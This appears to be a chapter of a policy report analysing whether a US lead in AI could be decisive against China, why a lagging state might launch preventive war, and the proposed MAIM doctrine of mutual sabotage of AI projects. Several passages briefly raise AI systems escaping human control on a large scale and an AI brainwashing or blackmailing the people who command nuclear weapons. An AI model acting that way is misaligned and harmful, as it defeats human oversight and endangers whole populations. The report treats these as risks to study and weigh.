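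More computing power also speeds up research, because AI can do more of the work and researchers can run more experiments at once. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. Research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, because some steps have to wait for others. A laboratory with that advantage could spend a six-month lead on safety work, let its rival catch up, and then regain the lead in a little under seven months by gaining 0.9 months on its rival every month.

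This is a better reason to think the United States has room for caution than any figure for the gap between models, but it has weaknesses. China could pool its computing power while American companies continued to compete. If four companies each had a quarter of the American total, each would have only 2.25 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project and, by the same square-root rule, would do research 1.5 times as fast. Beijing could also narrow the gap in computing power by letting in the hundreds of thousands of American chips it has kept waiting in Hong Kong. Over a longer period, electricity may matter more than chips. Aschenbrenner noted that in a decade China had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total.

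### Could a lead defeat a nuclear power?

Aschenbrenner's main historical example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to prepare its defences, but a US-led coalition with technology 20 or 30 years ahead defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

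Aschenbrenner's figures imply progress at a little over ten times the normal speed. At ten times, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, similar to the technological gap in the Gulf War, but a six-month lead equals only five. For six months to equal 25 years, military technology would have to advance 50 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is very rapid, perhaps because the first superintelligent hackers could shut down an enemy's forces. The claim that the present lead could be decisive therefore depends on a much faster explosion than the one in his central example.

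Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Fearon, in his essay for the RAND collection, explains why that matters more than any difference in technology. Until 1945 a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but nuclear weapons allow it to destroy the cities first. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Washington has not been able to stop North Korea's nuclear programme, despite an enormous advantage in wealth and conventional weapons.

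Fearon compares older conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. Nuclear powers in a crisis are closer to bidders at an auction, who bid by accepting greater risks of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may bid higher even if it is weaker. To escape this auction, a country with superintelligence would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

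#### Finding submarines and launchers

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, launchers on trucks, aircraft and any hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and tiny drones to make this possible. Fearon replies that the plan would involve thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody could rehearse it against the real target. If an attack had a thousand steps, each 99.9% reliable, and all of them had to work, it would succeed about 37% of the time. An attacker could improve those odds with spare sensors and weapons, but it would still have no real attack to check its estimate against.

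The defender can make the search harder at fairly low cost. If it has 50 mobile launchers and 450 convincing decoys, and the attacker has 400 weapons that never miss but cannot tell launchers from decoys, ten launchers will survive on average. Fearon draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining the data from all the sensors in such a search may be too hard for any machine to compute. If the oceans became transparent to sensors, countries could move submarines to large lakes in their own territory, such as Lake Superior or China's Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

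#### Stopping missiles

Missile defence has to be almost perfect to cancel a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles and drones, of which Israel and its allies stopped 99%. That was a success against conventional weapons, but the same rate against 300 nuclear warheads would let three through, and each could destroy a city.

Aschenbrenner relies on mass-produced interceptors to close such gaps. Fearon thinks attackers would still have the advantage, because they could use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. They could also deliver bombs without missiles, by sending them on underwater drones or smuggling them into the enemy's country in advance. Russia has already responded in this way by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, which Fearon links to Russian worries about American missile defence.

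Some of these countermeasures would preserve deterrence but be frighteningly dangerous. A government that hid nuclear weapons in a rival's ports would have to worry about theft, accidents and discovery. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore a threatened deterrent could create new dangers.

#### Attacking command systems

An attacker might block the orders to fire the weapons rather than attack the weapons themselves. Superintelligence would probably help most with this approach, because blocking orders depends more on finding software flaws than on building equipment. Fearon proposes protecting command systems by cutting them off from outside networks, using strong encryption and giving crews printed codes. Even a successful attack might disable communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons before the other side recovered.

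Disconnecting a system from the internet does not fully protect it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reached a plant that was not connected to the internet. Submarines and mobile launchers also need to receive signals from outside. Fearon admits that he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, though he adds that there might then be worse problems than nuclear war.

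#### Who has the better argument?

Fearon argues that a government would be too unsure that a disarming strike would succeed to try one. He does not show that such a strike is impossible, and a leader who cared little about retaliation might try one anyway. His argument also depends on the defender having time to respond. A country without advanced AI would have to design its decoys and rebuild its command systems at human speed while its rival invented new weapons much faster.

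The leader may also run out of time. A shield of interceptors or an army of drones requires factories, and a country with a lead of only a few months may not finish them before its rival has superintelligence too. Aschenbrenner's view is most plausible if the lead lasts several years and includes automated industry. With a lead of a few months, his view depends almost entirely on hacking, and Fearon's is more convincing unless defenders have left their command systems badly exposed.

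Informal estimates of the chance that a lead would prove decisive differ widely. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, gives a country that develops superintelligence alone a better than 50% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, which might come through economic growth, new weapons or the loss of its rivals' nuclear deterrents. A commenter who had spent some time on the question put the chance below 10%, because almost none of the proposed weapons would reliably provide such an advantage. Both numbers are personal opinions given without a calculation.

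### What intelligence cannot win

A country with a large military lead might be unable to defeat a nuclear power but still use that lead in smaller wars. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania, 2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that war limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve.

One limit is that enemies try to be unpredictable. If a general chooses between two routes by tossing a coin, even the best possible opponent will guess right only half the time. Many famous victories were gambles of this kind. Germany defeated France in 1940 by sending its main attack through the Ardennes while the Allies rushed forces into the Low Countries. If the Allies had noticed in time, they could have cut the German army off. An AI might have identified the same plan as the best one available, but it would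 still have been a gamble.

Other factors also limit the advantage that speed gives. Armies adapt quickly to new weapons, as both sides in Ukraine have done by using jamming and simple nets against drones. A force run by AI would lose equipment too, so its success would depend on how fast its factories could replace the losses. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between advanced armies and unprepared ones, but to give a smaller advantage over another advanced army. A country may also win battles without getting the political result it wants. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not establish the kind of government it hoped for.

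These points apply less well to superintelligence than to AGI, because the examples come from wars between people, and an AI that could design new weapons every week might not leave an enemy time to adapt. But the points do apply well to a lead of a few months between two industrial powers that both already use AI heavily.

A modest lead could still matter greatly in a war over Taiwan. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific in the first stage of an invasion. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attacking troops have to cross open ground, but that would help little if China had the new systems first and the defenders had no time to copy them. This is a sound reason for Washington to avoid falling behind in particular military uses of AI, but doing so does not require racing to build superintelligence.

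### Gains and losses beyond the battlefield

CNAS emphasises that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate the world. It would have to apply the technology to important tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and it might not always succeed. CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. AGI could increase economic growth and industrial output, give one government more influence over information around the world, lead to new military capabilities, escape human control on a large scale, or have political effects that strengthen or weaken a country.

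On this account, a country could lose power by reaching AGI first. A system that escaped control might do the most damage to the country that built it, and rapid change might divide that country's society. Bauschard criticises Amodei for overlooking this loss of control when he discusses China. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but he imagines AI under a Chinese lead as a weapon that the Chinese state controls.

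The two countries may also benefit from AI in different ways. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley. If Chinese policymakers succeed in spreading AI through the economy, which Chan told Congress is their main aim, China could get more economic growth from slightly older models than the United States gets from the best ones. The United States would then lead in model quality, which is what most people measure, but its economy, which pays for its armed forces, might be losing ground to China's.

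### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

A lead over China gives American companies room to be cautious, but it does not ensure that they will be. They also compete with one another, and a company that pauses may lose customers to an American rival within weeks. Brundage observed in 2025 that outside testing of new models typically lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Some of the change came from better testing methods, but he attributes part of it to competition. Testing got shorter even though, by Anthropic's figures, the United States was about 18 months ahead of China for some of that time.

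The three leading American AI companies had also reserved the right in their safety policies to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. A national lead therefore does little for safety unless someone can make the companies slow down together. Amodei acknowledges this. Some of the coordination he wants among companies would be legally difficult, and he says it needs government support.

Some evidence suggests that caution would slow development less than its opponents fear. Parrack notes that by the autumn of 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A steadier pace might have been as fast overall if it had avoided those failures. The same amount of time could also be used to protect laboratories from spies, which would make the remaining lead more secure. But OpenAI paused after incidents had happened, so its pauses do not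 show that a company or government would give up part of its lead in advance, while the danger was still uncertain and a rival was close behind.

### Too small to win, large enough to frighten

American proposals give some reason to doubt the last premise, that rivals will let the leader stay ahead. CNAS advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. If American strategists would not accept a Chinese lead, they can hardly count on Beijing to accept an American one. Bauschard similarly warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window".

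A lead can be too small to secure victory and still large enough to frighten a rival, because the two governments need different degrees of certainty. In the earlier example of ten missile submarines, the attacker has a 60% chance of sinking them all. A sane government would not attack on those odds, since it would have a 40% chance of losing its cities. But if the submarines' owner is wrong to assume that the attacker is sane, it has a 60% chance of losing its deterrent, a risk it cannot safely ignore.

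A wide range of leads lies between one that frightens nobody and one that guarantees victory. In this range, the leader has made an enemy more afraid without gaining the power to protect itself from that enemy. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, almost every achievable lead falls within it. Aschenbrenner hopes the United States can pass through this range quickly, but it would have to do so while its rival still had a working nuclear arsenal.

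The rival will also be guessing about the lead, because it cannot see inside American data centres and has to rely partly on what Americans say. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, even if they are mistaken. Weisiger expects AI to destabilise relations between great powers only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate military effects. When Americans call a coming lead decisive in order to win support for it at home, Chinese leaders hear the claim too.

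## Preventive war: why a state falling behind might attack

A government that believes such claims may decide that fighting soon is safer than waiting. A state starts a preventive war to avoid facing a stronger rival later, whereas it starts a pre-emptive war because an attack seems imminent. In RAND's collection, Karl Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. Many writers on AI call any early strike "pre-emptive", but most of the attacks they discuss would be preventive, because the target would be a research project rather than an army about to move.

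### Why rational states would fight at all

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that could foresee its result should both prefer to agree to that result without fighting. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. The stronger has a 70% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. Fighting would therefore be worth 60 on average to the stronger country and 20 to the weaker. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger country between 60 and 80 leaves both better off than war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to find such a split.

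One of his answers is private information. Each government knows more about its own forces and resolve than the other does, and has a reason to exaggerate both to get a better deal. If the weaker country in the example wrongly believes it has a 60% chance of winning, it will demand at least 50. The stronger country wants at least 60, so no division of 100 can satisfy both.

Delaney thinks AI will make this problem worse, because a government cannot easily see what a rival's models can do. He expects outsiders to know even less once companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. He thinks more openness would probably help, though a government that learned exactly how far behind it was might become more frightened.

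Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer to war fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. Delaney gives the example of Ukraine, which might accept some loss of territory in return for a ceasefire if it could be sure that Russia would not try to take more later. Governments usually keep agreements partly because they would lose trade and military cooperation by breaking them. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such penalties, so its earlier promises would not bind it.

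Delaney argues that a state falling behind would much prefer a guaranteed share of the wealth from its rival's superintelligence to a nuclear war. In his view, the obstacle to peace is that nobody could guarantee that share, not the superintelligence itself. He suggests that AI might provide two remedies: reliable lie detection, which would show whether leaders meant to keep their treaties, and AI systems that refuse to help their own country overpower others. Neither would reassure a state that could not check how the system worked or whether its owners could retrain it.

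Fearon also considered prizes that the two sides cannot divide, such as a holy site, but thought them a less convincing explanation for war because states can trade other things or even draw lots. Only one side can have a decisive advantage, but the two sides could still divide its benefits. The main obstacle is again commitment, because the side with the advantage might not keep a promise to share them.

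In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell worked out when this obstacle leads to war. A rising state can make concessions now to keep the peace, but it cannot credibly promise a share of its future gains, because it will later be strong enough to take that share back. Modest concessions each year are enough if power shifts slowly, but if the shift is large and fast, the declining state may gain more by fighting while it still has a chance than by accepting everything the rising state could offer today.

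### A worked example

In this report's own example, which uses illustrative round numbers, two states dispute a prize that yields 1 a year. Both value next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's, so owning the prize forever is worth 10. The state that is behind in AI has a 50% chance of winning a war today, at a cost of c, so fighting is worth 5 − c to it.

If the lagging state waits, the most its rival can offer this year is the whole yield, 1. With probability r, the rival then gains a decisive advantage and the lagging state gets nothing from then on. Otherwise its position stays worth 5 − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most:

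1 + 0.9 × (1 − r) × (5 − c)

The state does better by fighting when the value of fighting, 5 − c, exceeds the value of waiting. If c is 1, fighting is worth 4, and is the better choice once r exceeds 1/6, or about 17%. If c is 3, fighting is worth only 2, and r has to exceed 4/9, or about 44%. If c is 4 or more, fighting is never better, because it is worth no more than the 1 that the state could have this year by waiting.

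Powell's point about speed follows from the same numbers. With c at 1, the rival can buy peace as long as the lagging state expects the value of its position to fall from 4 to no lower than about 3.3 within the year. A decline from 4 to 1 in steps of 0.3 over ten years could therefore happen without war. If the same decline took one year, waiting would be worth at most 1.9, so the state would do better to fight.

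The example makes war look more attractive than it would usually be. The lagging state has only two choices, whereas a real state could also spy, copy, find allies or try to catch up. The state in the example knows the risk, the harm it would suffer in a war and its chance of winning, and it is certain that a rival with a decisive advantage would leave it nothing. Above all, the example assumes that a successful attack ends the rival's programme for good.

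An attack that only delays the programme is worth much less. Suppose winning the war gives the state the prize until the rival recovers, after which the rival completes its project and the state gets nothing. The table shows how high the risk r must then be for war to be worthwhile.

| Cost of war (c) | Attack ends the programme | Attack delays it ten years | Attack delays it five years |
|---|---|---|---|
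| 1 | 17% | 38% | 95% |
| 2 | 26% | 77% | Never |
| 3 | 44% | Never | Never |
| 4 or more | Never | Never | Never |

The state might use the extra years to catch up, in which case the true thresholds would be lower than those in the last two columns. But delaying the rival by only a year or two would not justify even the least damaging of these wars. An attack on data centres might achieve no more than that, since the rival would still have its researchers and probably copies of its models.

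The cost c also has to include the risk of nuclear war. Suppose a limited strike costs 1 in itself, and a nuclear war would cost 50, five times the value of the prize. A 2% chance that the strike leads to nuclear war raises c to 2. A 6% chance raises it to 4, which would rule out the attack even if the state were certain it was about to lose the race.

That result changes if leaders think subjugation is much worse than getting nothing. Suppose they value it at −10, whether it follows a lost war or a rival's decisive advantage. At c = 4, fighting is now worth −4, and waiting is worth even less once r exceeds about 26%. Telling a rival that losing the race would mean permanent subjugation can therefore make it prefer a war it would otherwise have avoided.

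### What states have done before

Governments have often considered preventive attacks on nuclear programmes and sometimes carried them out. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq then pursued a larger, secret programme that ended only after the 1991 Gulf War. Israel also destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria did not retaliate. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and officials soon disagreed about whether the attacks had set the programme back by months or years.

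States usually did not carry out plans to attack stronger countries. In 1963 American officials sounded out Moscow about acting against China's nuclear programme, but the Soviet leadership was not interested. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, a month before China tested its first bomb. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react if Moscow attacked Chinese nuclear sites, but no attack followed. The Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's Yongbyon reactor in 1994 but negotiated instead, partly because millions of people in Seoul were within range of North Korean artillery.

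After the attacks of September 2001, American leaders promised to strike potential adversaries before they attacked, according to a RAND study of the policy. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, largely on the grounds that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but found no stockpiles. An attack on a secret AI project could rest on equally bad intelligence.

States have so far bombed nuclear programmes only in countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, which is encouraging for the United States and China because both have them. But nuclear weapons mostly make a new nuclear power harder to attack, whereas AGI realists expect superintelligence to give its owner power over everyone else. A government that agreed with them might accept risks that Johnson's advisers would not.

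Mueller's example of a desperate attacker is Japan in 1941. The United States had cut off Japan's oil, and Japanese leaders expected their navy to grow weaker every month. They attacked a country with a far larger economy because peace on the available terms looked worse to them than a war they might well lose. He thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race could plausibly feel the same. The threat of heavy losses may therefore not deter a state that sees no tolerable future without attacking.

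### Reasons to race are also reasons to attack

Katzke and Futerman argue that an American race to superintelligence makes sense only if superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and if governments understand this and care above all about survival. On the same assumptions, they argue, the Chinese government would see an American project as a threat to its existence and would have a strong reason to stop it. Americans who use these assumptions to persuade Congress to race are therefore also giving Beijing an argument for stopping the project.

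They see three ways in which the United States might avoid this danger:

- **China does not realise how important superintelligence is.** This contradicts the assumption that governments understand what is at stake.
- **The American project stays secret.** Katzke and Futerman consider this unlikely because of its scale. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument, adds that rivals could watch energy use and the movements of leading researchers, and that even the Manhattan Project leaked.
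- **China believes that it can win.** It would then prefer to keep racing, but the race would have to be close, and the United States could not be sure of victory.

The last of these is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on a comfortable lead. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, such a lead removes China's hope of winning peacefully and makes an attack more attractive. A narrow lead gives China less reason to attack, but leaves the leader no time for caution.

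Full-scale war would be as dangerous for China as American superintelligence, so Katzke and Futerman expect any attack to be limited. China might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons to destroy enough American infrastructure to end the US lead, hoping that Washington would not respond with a full nuclear strike. They suggest that having non-nuclear options could make China more likely to attack, because a non-nuclear attack would seem less likely to bring nuclear retaliation. China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but they note that its recent nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on the promise.

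This argument is better at explaining why a state might want to attack than at predicting that it would. A government can be terrified of a rival's project and still find that every way of attacking it would fail or do more harm than good. China would have options besides the two that AI Frontiers describes, permanent subordination and military action. Mueller suggests that Beijing might let the Americans get to AGI first and then put the technology to better use. Espionage would fit that strategy better than an attack, which could ruin it. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

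The argument also does not apply to people who want American leadership in AI but do not expect a decisive advantage. Someone who thinks AI will change military power gradually sees no single project that China would have to stop. Katzke and Futerman accept this and say that trying to keep a general technological lead need not involve a race to superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that belief in a decisive advantage is enough to give states a reason for preventive war. They add that this danger would remain even if every leading AI system did what its developers intended. Such reliability might even increase the danger, since a state has more to fear from a weapon that its enemy can control.

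### When would leaders choose to attack?

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine the conditions for preventive war in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

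Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises:

1. The kind of shift in power that leaders expect.
2. How well the different preventive strategies would work.
3. What those strategies would cost.
4. Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including excessive demands that it might make once it is stronger.

The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to come quickly and last. The danger falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because that gives a state that is behind time to catch up.

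The worked example above includes the first three variables but assumes the worst about the fourth. Suppose there were only a 50% chance that a rival with a decisive advantage would use it to take everything, and that otherwise the lagging state kept its position. At c = 1, the lagging state would gain from war only if r exceeded a third, instead of a sixth. The leading state can therefore reduce the risk of war by convincing its rival that its intentions are good, even if the balance of power keeps shifting.

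The finding about monopolies suggests that winning the race might not end the danger of preventive war. A state that already had AGI would know that the technology worked, and it might expect a quick victory. Suppose the leader in the example has a 90% chance of winning a war and would lose 1 by fighting, so that war is worth 8 to it. If its rival catches up, the leader's position will be worth 4. War becomes the leader's better choice once the yearly chance of the rival catching up exceeds about 6%, compared with a threshold of 17% for the lagging state. The rival can offer little that would persuade the leader not to attack, because the leader already expects to win almost everything.

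This calculation depends heavily on war doing little damage. If the other side could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, the damage could easily be too great for the leader as well. The leader is therefore most likely to attack if the other state has no nuclear weapons, or if it believes, rightly or not, that AI has protected it from retaliation.

#### The effect of belief

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter about AI research, argues that teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but could also make them more willing to attack. He does not think informing them is obviously right, but he does not recommend keeping them uninformed either. Leaders who first learned about the technology during a crisis might react even worse.

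RAND exercises provide some evidence for this effect. Participants were asked how the US government should respond to a sudden advance in AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who saw an advantage in getting AGI first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. An exercise has no real casualties, and "more aggressive" need not mean an attack, so this is evidence of the effect's direction but not its size.

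The beliefs that might lead a state to start a preventive war currently seem weak in China. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts regard the competition as gradual and do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models can lead to superintelligence. A government that thinks its rival's approach will fail has no reason to risk war to stop it.

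### Why an attack might never come

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would start a preventive war under present conditions. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over what looked like harmless activity, and they find it hard to imagine either state doing that.

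Disbelief is the least durable of these protections, because further progress in AI could end it. AI's apparent harmlessness may last longer. A reader of Delaney's essay predicted that outsiders would see even superintelligence mostly as a benign commercial product, with military uses that were hard to see at first. On this view, other governments would react as they did to the spread of computers in armed forces rather than as they did to the first nuclear weapons. They would have no obvious reason to attack, but they might also notice the danger late and have to decide in a hurry.

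Nuclear weapons provide the strongest protection against preventive attack, but Rendall and colleagues allow an exception. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles removed from the island. President Kennedy put the chance of war at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers. A government might accept a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's best AI systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

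The Cuban case only partly supports the exception. Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an immediate air strike, and the crisis ended in a bargain. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, while the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Each side could watch the other's missiles leave. A bargain over AI research would be harder because the two sides may have nothing so visible to withdraw.

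### Taiwan

If AI competition led to war between the United States and China, the war would more likely begin over Taiwan than with an attack on either country's data centres. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

Taiwan's chip factories are a target for preventive action. A Chinese blockade could cut off much of the supply of advanced chips to American companies without attacking American territory. Export controls may have made such an interruption less harmful to China, because Washington already denies it the best chips, but China would still suffer enormous economic harm. Chips that American companies had already installed would also go on working, so a blockade could slow the growth of American computing power over several years but would do little to stop a project that was months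 from completion.

The race could also affect when China acts against Taiwan. Suppose Beijing wants control of the island and expects American AI to make an invasion impossible within five years. It would then face a conventional form of the commitment problem, because Washington would later be in a stronger position to break any promise it made about Taiwan's future. Beijing might therefore start a war soon that it might otherwise never start, even if it gave no thought to superintelligence. If Beijing instead expected Chinese AI to close the gap, it would have a reason to wait.

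A war that began for other reasons could also lead to attacks on AI industries. Mueller points out that if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI industry to put pressure on it or weaken its economy and armed forces. Much of what discourages such an attack in peacetime, including the fear of starting a war, would no longer apply.

AI is not necessarily the main danger in the Taiwan Strait. The dispute is much older than the competition over AI, and Chinese leaders deciding whether to invade would also weigh their chances of success, the likely American response and domestic politics. The AI race adds most to the danger if it convinces them that they must act by a certain date.

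### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the temptation to attack could keep the peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposed system of threatened sabotage MAIM, or mutual assured AI malfunction. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

The reasoning is that no great power would tolerate a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, because a rival that kept control of it could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, through anything from covert interference with model training to physical attacks on data centres. A government that expected this would see no point in making the bid, so if deterrence worked, no state would have to carry out the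 sabotage.

Sabotage could in principle replace war if its cost were low enough. In the worked example with c at 1 and r at 40%, the lagging state would do better to fight. If covert sabotage cut r to 10%, waiting would be worth 4.24 before subtracting the cost of sabotage, compared with 4 for fighting, so the state would prefer sabotage if it cost less than 0.24 a year. MAIM would also ease the commitment problem, because a state that could always stop its rival's project would not need to trust the rival's promises.

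But that margin is small. If a nuclear war counts as a loss of 50, a 0.5% yearly risk that sabotage leads to one would eliminate the margin. The proposal therefore depends on sabotage that works, that the rival cannot easily prevent, and that neither side treats as an act of war.

#### Unclear red lines

Deterrence works best when each side knows what the other will not tolerate. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticises Hendrycks and his co-authors on this point, among others. As Mazarr restates the criticism, there is no obvious threshold at which a state should attack, and intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

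Mazarr has since added that there may never be a single moment of danger. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to be much better at some tasks than at others. If he is right, a state may wait indefinitely for a clear sign of danger, or it may react to the first worrying step and attack a project that would never have threatened it.

A government could announce a precise limit, but Mueller notes that an opponent could then safely go right up to it, when a vaguer threat might have kept the opponent further away. In the RAND collection, Brundage distinguishes between striking a rival out of fear and threatening force against a state that has broken agreed safety standards. Such a threat would be clearer and easier to justify, but it would need an agreement that does not yet exist and a way to check that states were keeping it.

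#### Hidden and dispersed projects

Sabotage also has to stop the project. IAPS expects China to follow American AI closely, because American security is unlikely to keep Chinese spies out. That would help China find targets, but stopping the project would be harder. Mazarr says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

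The threat to destroy a rival's computing power might not be mutual, because the United States now has about nine times as much as China. If China somehow destroyed 80% of American computing power, the United States would still have 1.8 times as much as China. If the United States destroyed 80% of China's, China would be left with about 2% of the American total. China could do more damage if an American project depended on one very large site, but the United States would have strong reasons to avoid such dependence.

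Other critics raised related doubts soon after the proposal appeared. David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of losing control of AI, set out changes that MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Delaney, was another critique. Delaney takes the danger of war seriously but rejects this remedy, which is consistent because a state can have a strong motive to attack even if sabotage would be ineffective.

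It is also hard to know whom to threaten. Private companies lead American AI development, while governments make and receive threats of sabotage. A Chinese warning would restrain an American company only if Washington were able and willing to make the company stop. The companies might also decide that their best response to the threat was to finish sooner, because a side that reached superintelligence before the attack could probably prevent it. Mazarr argues that MAIM offers little protection against that response.

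#### Escalation

Under mutual assured destruction, each superpower could wait because it could still retaliate after a first strike. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival finishes its AI project, while the evidence is still uncertain. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful, because it makes striking first part of the system.

Retaliation against sabotage would be hard to keep limited. A state that is losing the AI race may welcome an exchange in which each side damages the other's AI industry, because it has less to lose. Mueller and his colleagues compare this to giving up a rook to take an opponent's queen. To deter the losing state, the leader has to threaten it with something worse than damage to its AI industry, which takes the conflict beyond AI from the start.

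Covert operations avoid some of this danger but are harder to deter, because a state that expects to remain unidentified has less reason to fear retaliation. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less, so states may have to choose between secrecy and effectiveness. In Root's game models of the race, mutual sabotage is the stable outcome, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. This suggests that states could settle into sabotaging each other without becoming safer.

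#### The reply

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers. They argue that the attempt to build superintelligence creates the incentive for conflict, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, because no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Governments would be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, they argue, so it is better to channel that impulse into a system of deterrence and take measures to make it more stable.

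This is a good answer to the complaint that MAIM would bring threats into an otherwise peaceful competition. If the danger of attack already exists, critics have to compare MAIM with a tense race in which nobody has discussed red lines or ways to limit escalation. Agreeing in advance on which responses to expect might prevent some misunderstandings.

The reply is weaker if the incentive to attack depends on what leaders believe. Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely, and Mazarr finds that neither government currently expects a sudden and decisive loss. A public doctrine under which both governments prepare for such a loss could create some of the fear it is meant to manage. Hendrycks and Khoja's case for the doctrine is therefore strongest once an intelligence explosion is visibly under way and both sides are already considering attack, and weaker before then.

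### Protection or vulnerability

Several of MAIM's critics would rather make AI projects hard to attack. Clark quotes the RAND study's recommendation to disperse, harden and duplicate data centres so that no single loss could stop development. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to back the promise with better intelligence, continued investment and much greater resilience throughout society. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose a more resilient AI industry and defences against whatever new military abilities AI gives an adversary. They consider avoiding disaster on the way to AGI more important than winning the race.

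Resilience reduces the temptation to attack by shortening the delay an attack could cause. In the worked example with c at 1, cutting the delay from ten years to five raises the risk at which war becomes worthwhile from 38% to 95%. Protection also poses little direct threat to anyone. However, it can be expensive, and Mueller warns that it may achieve little if it leaves other weak points exposed.

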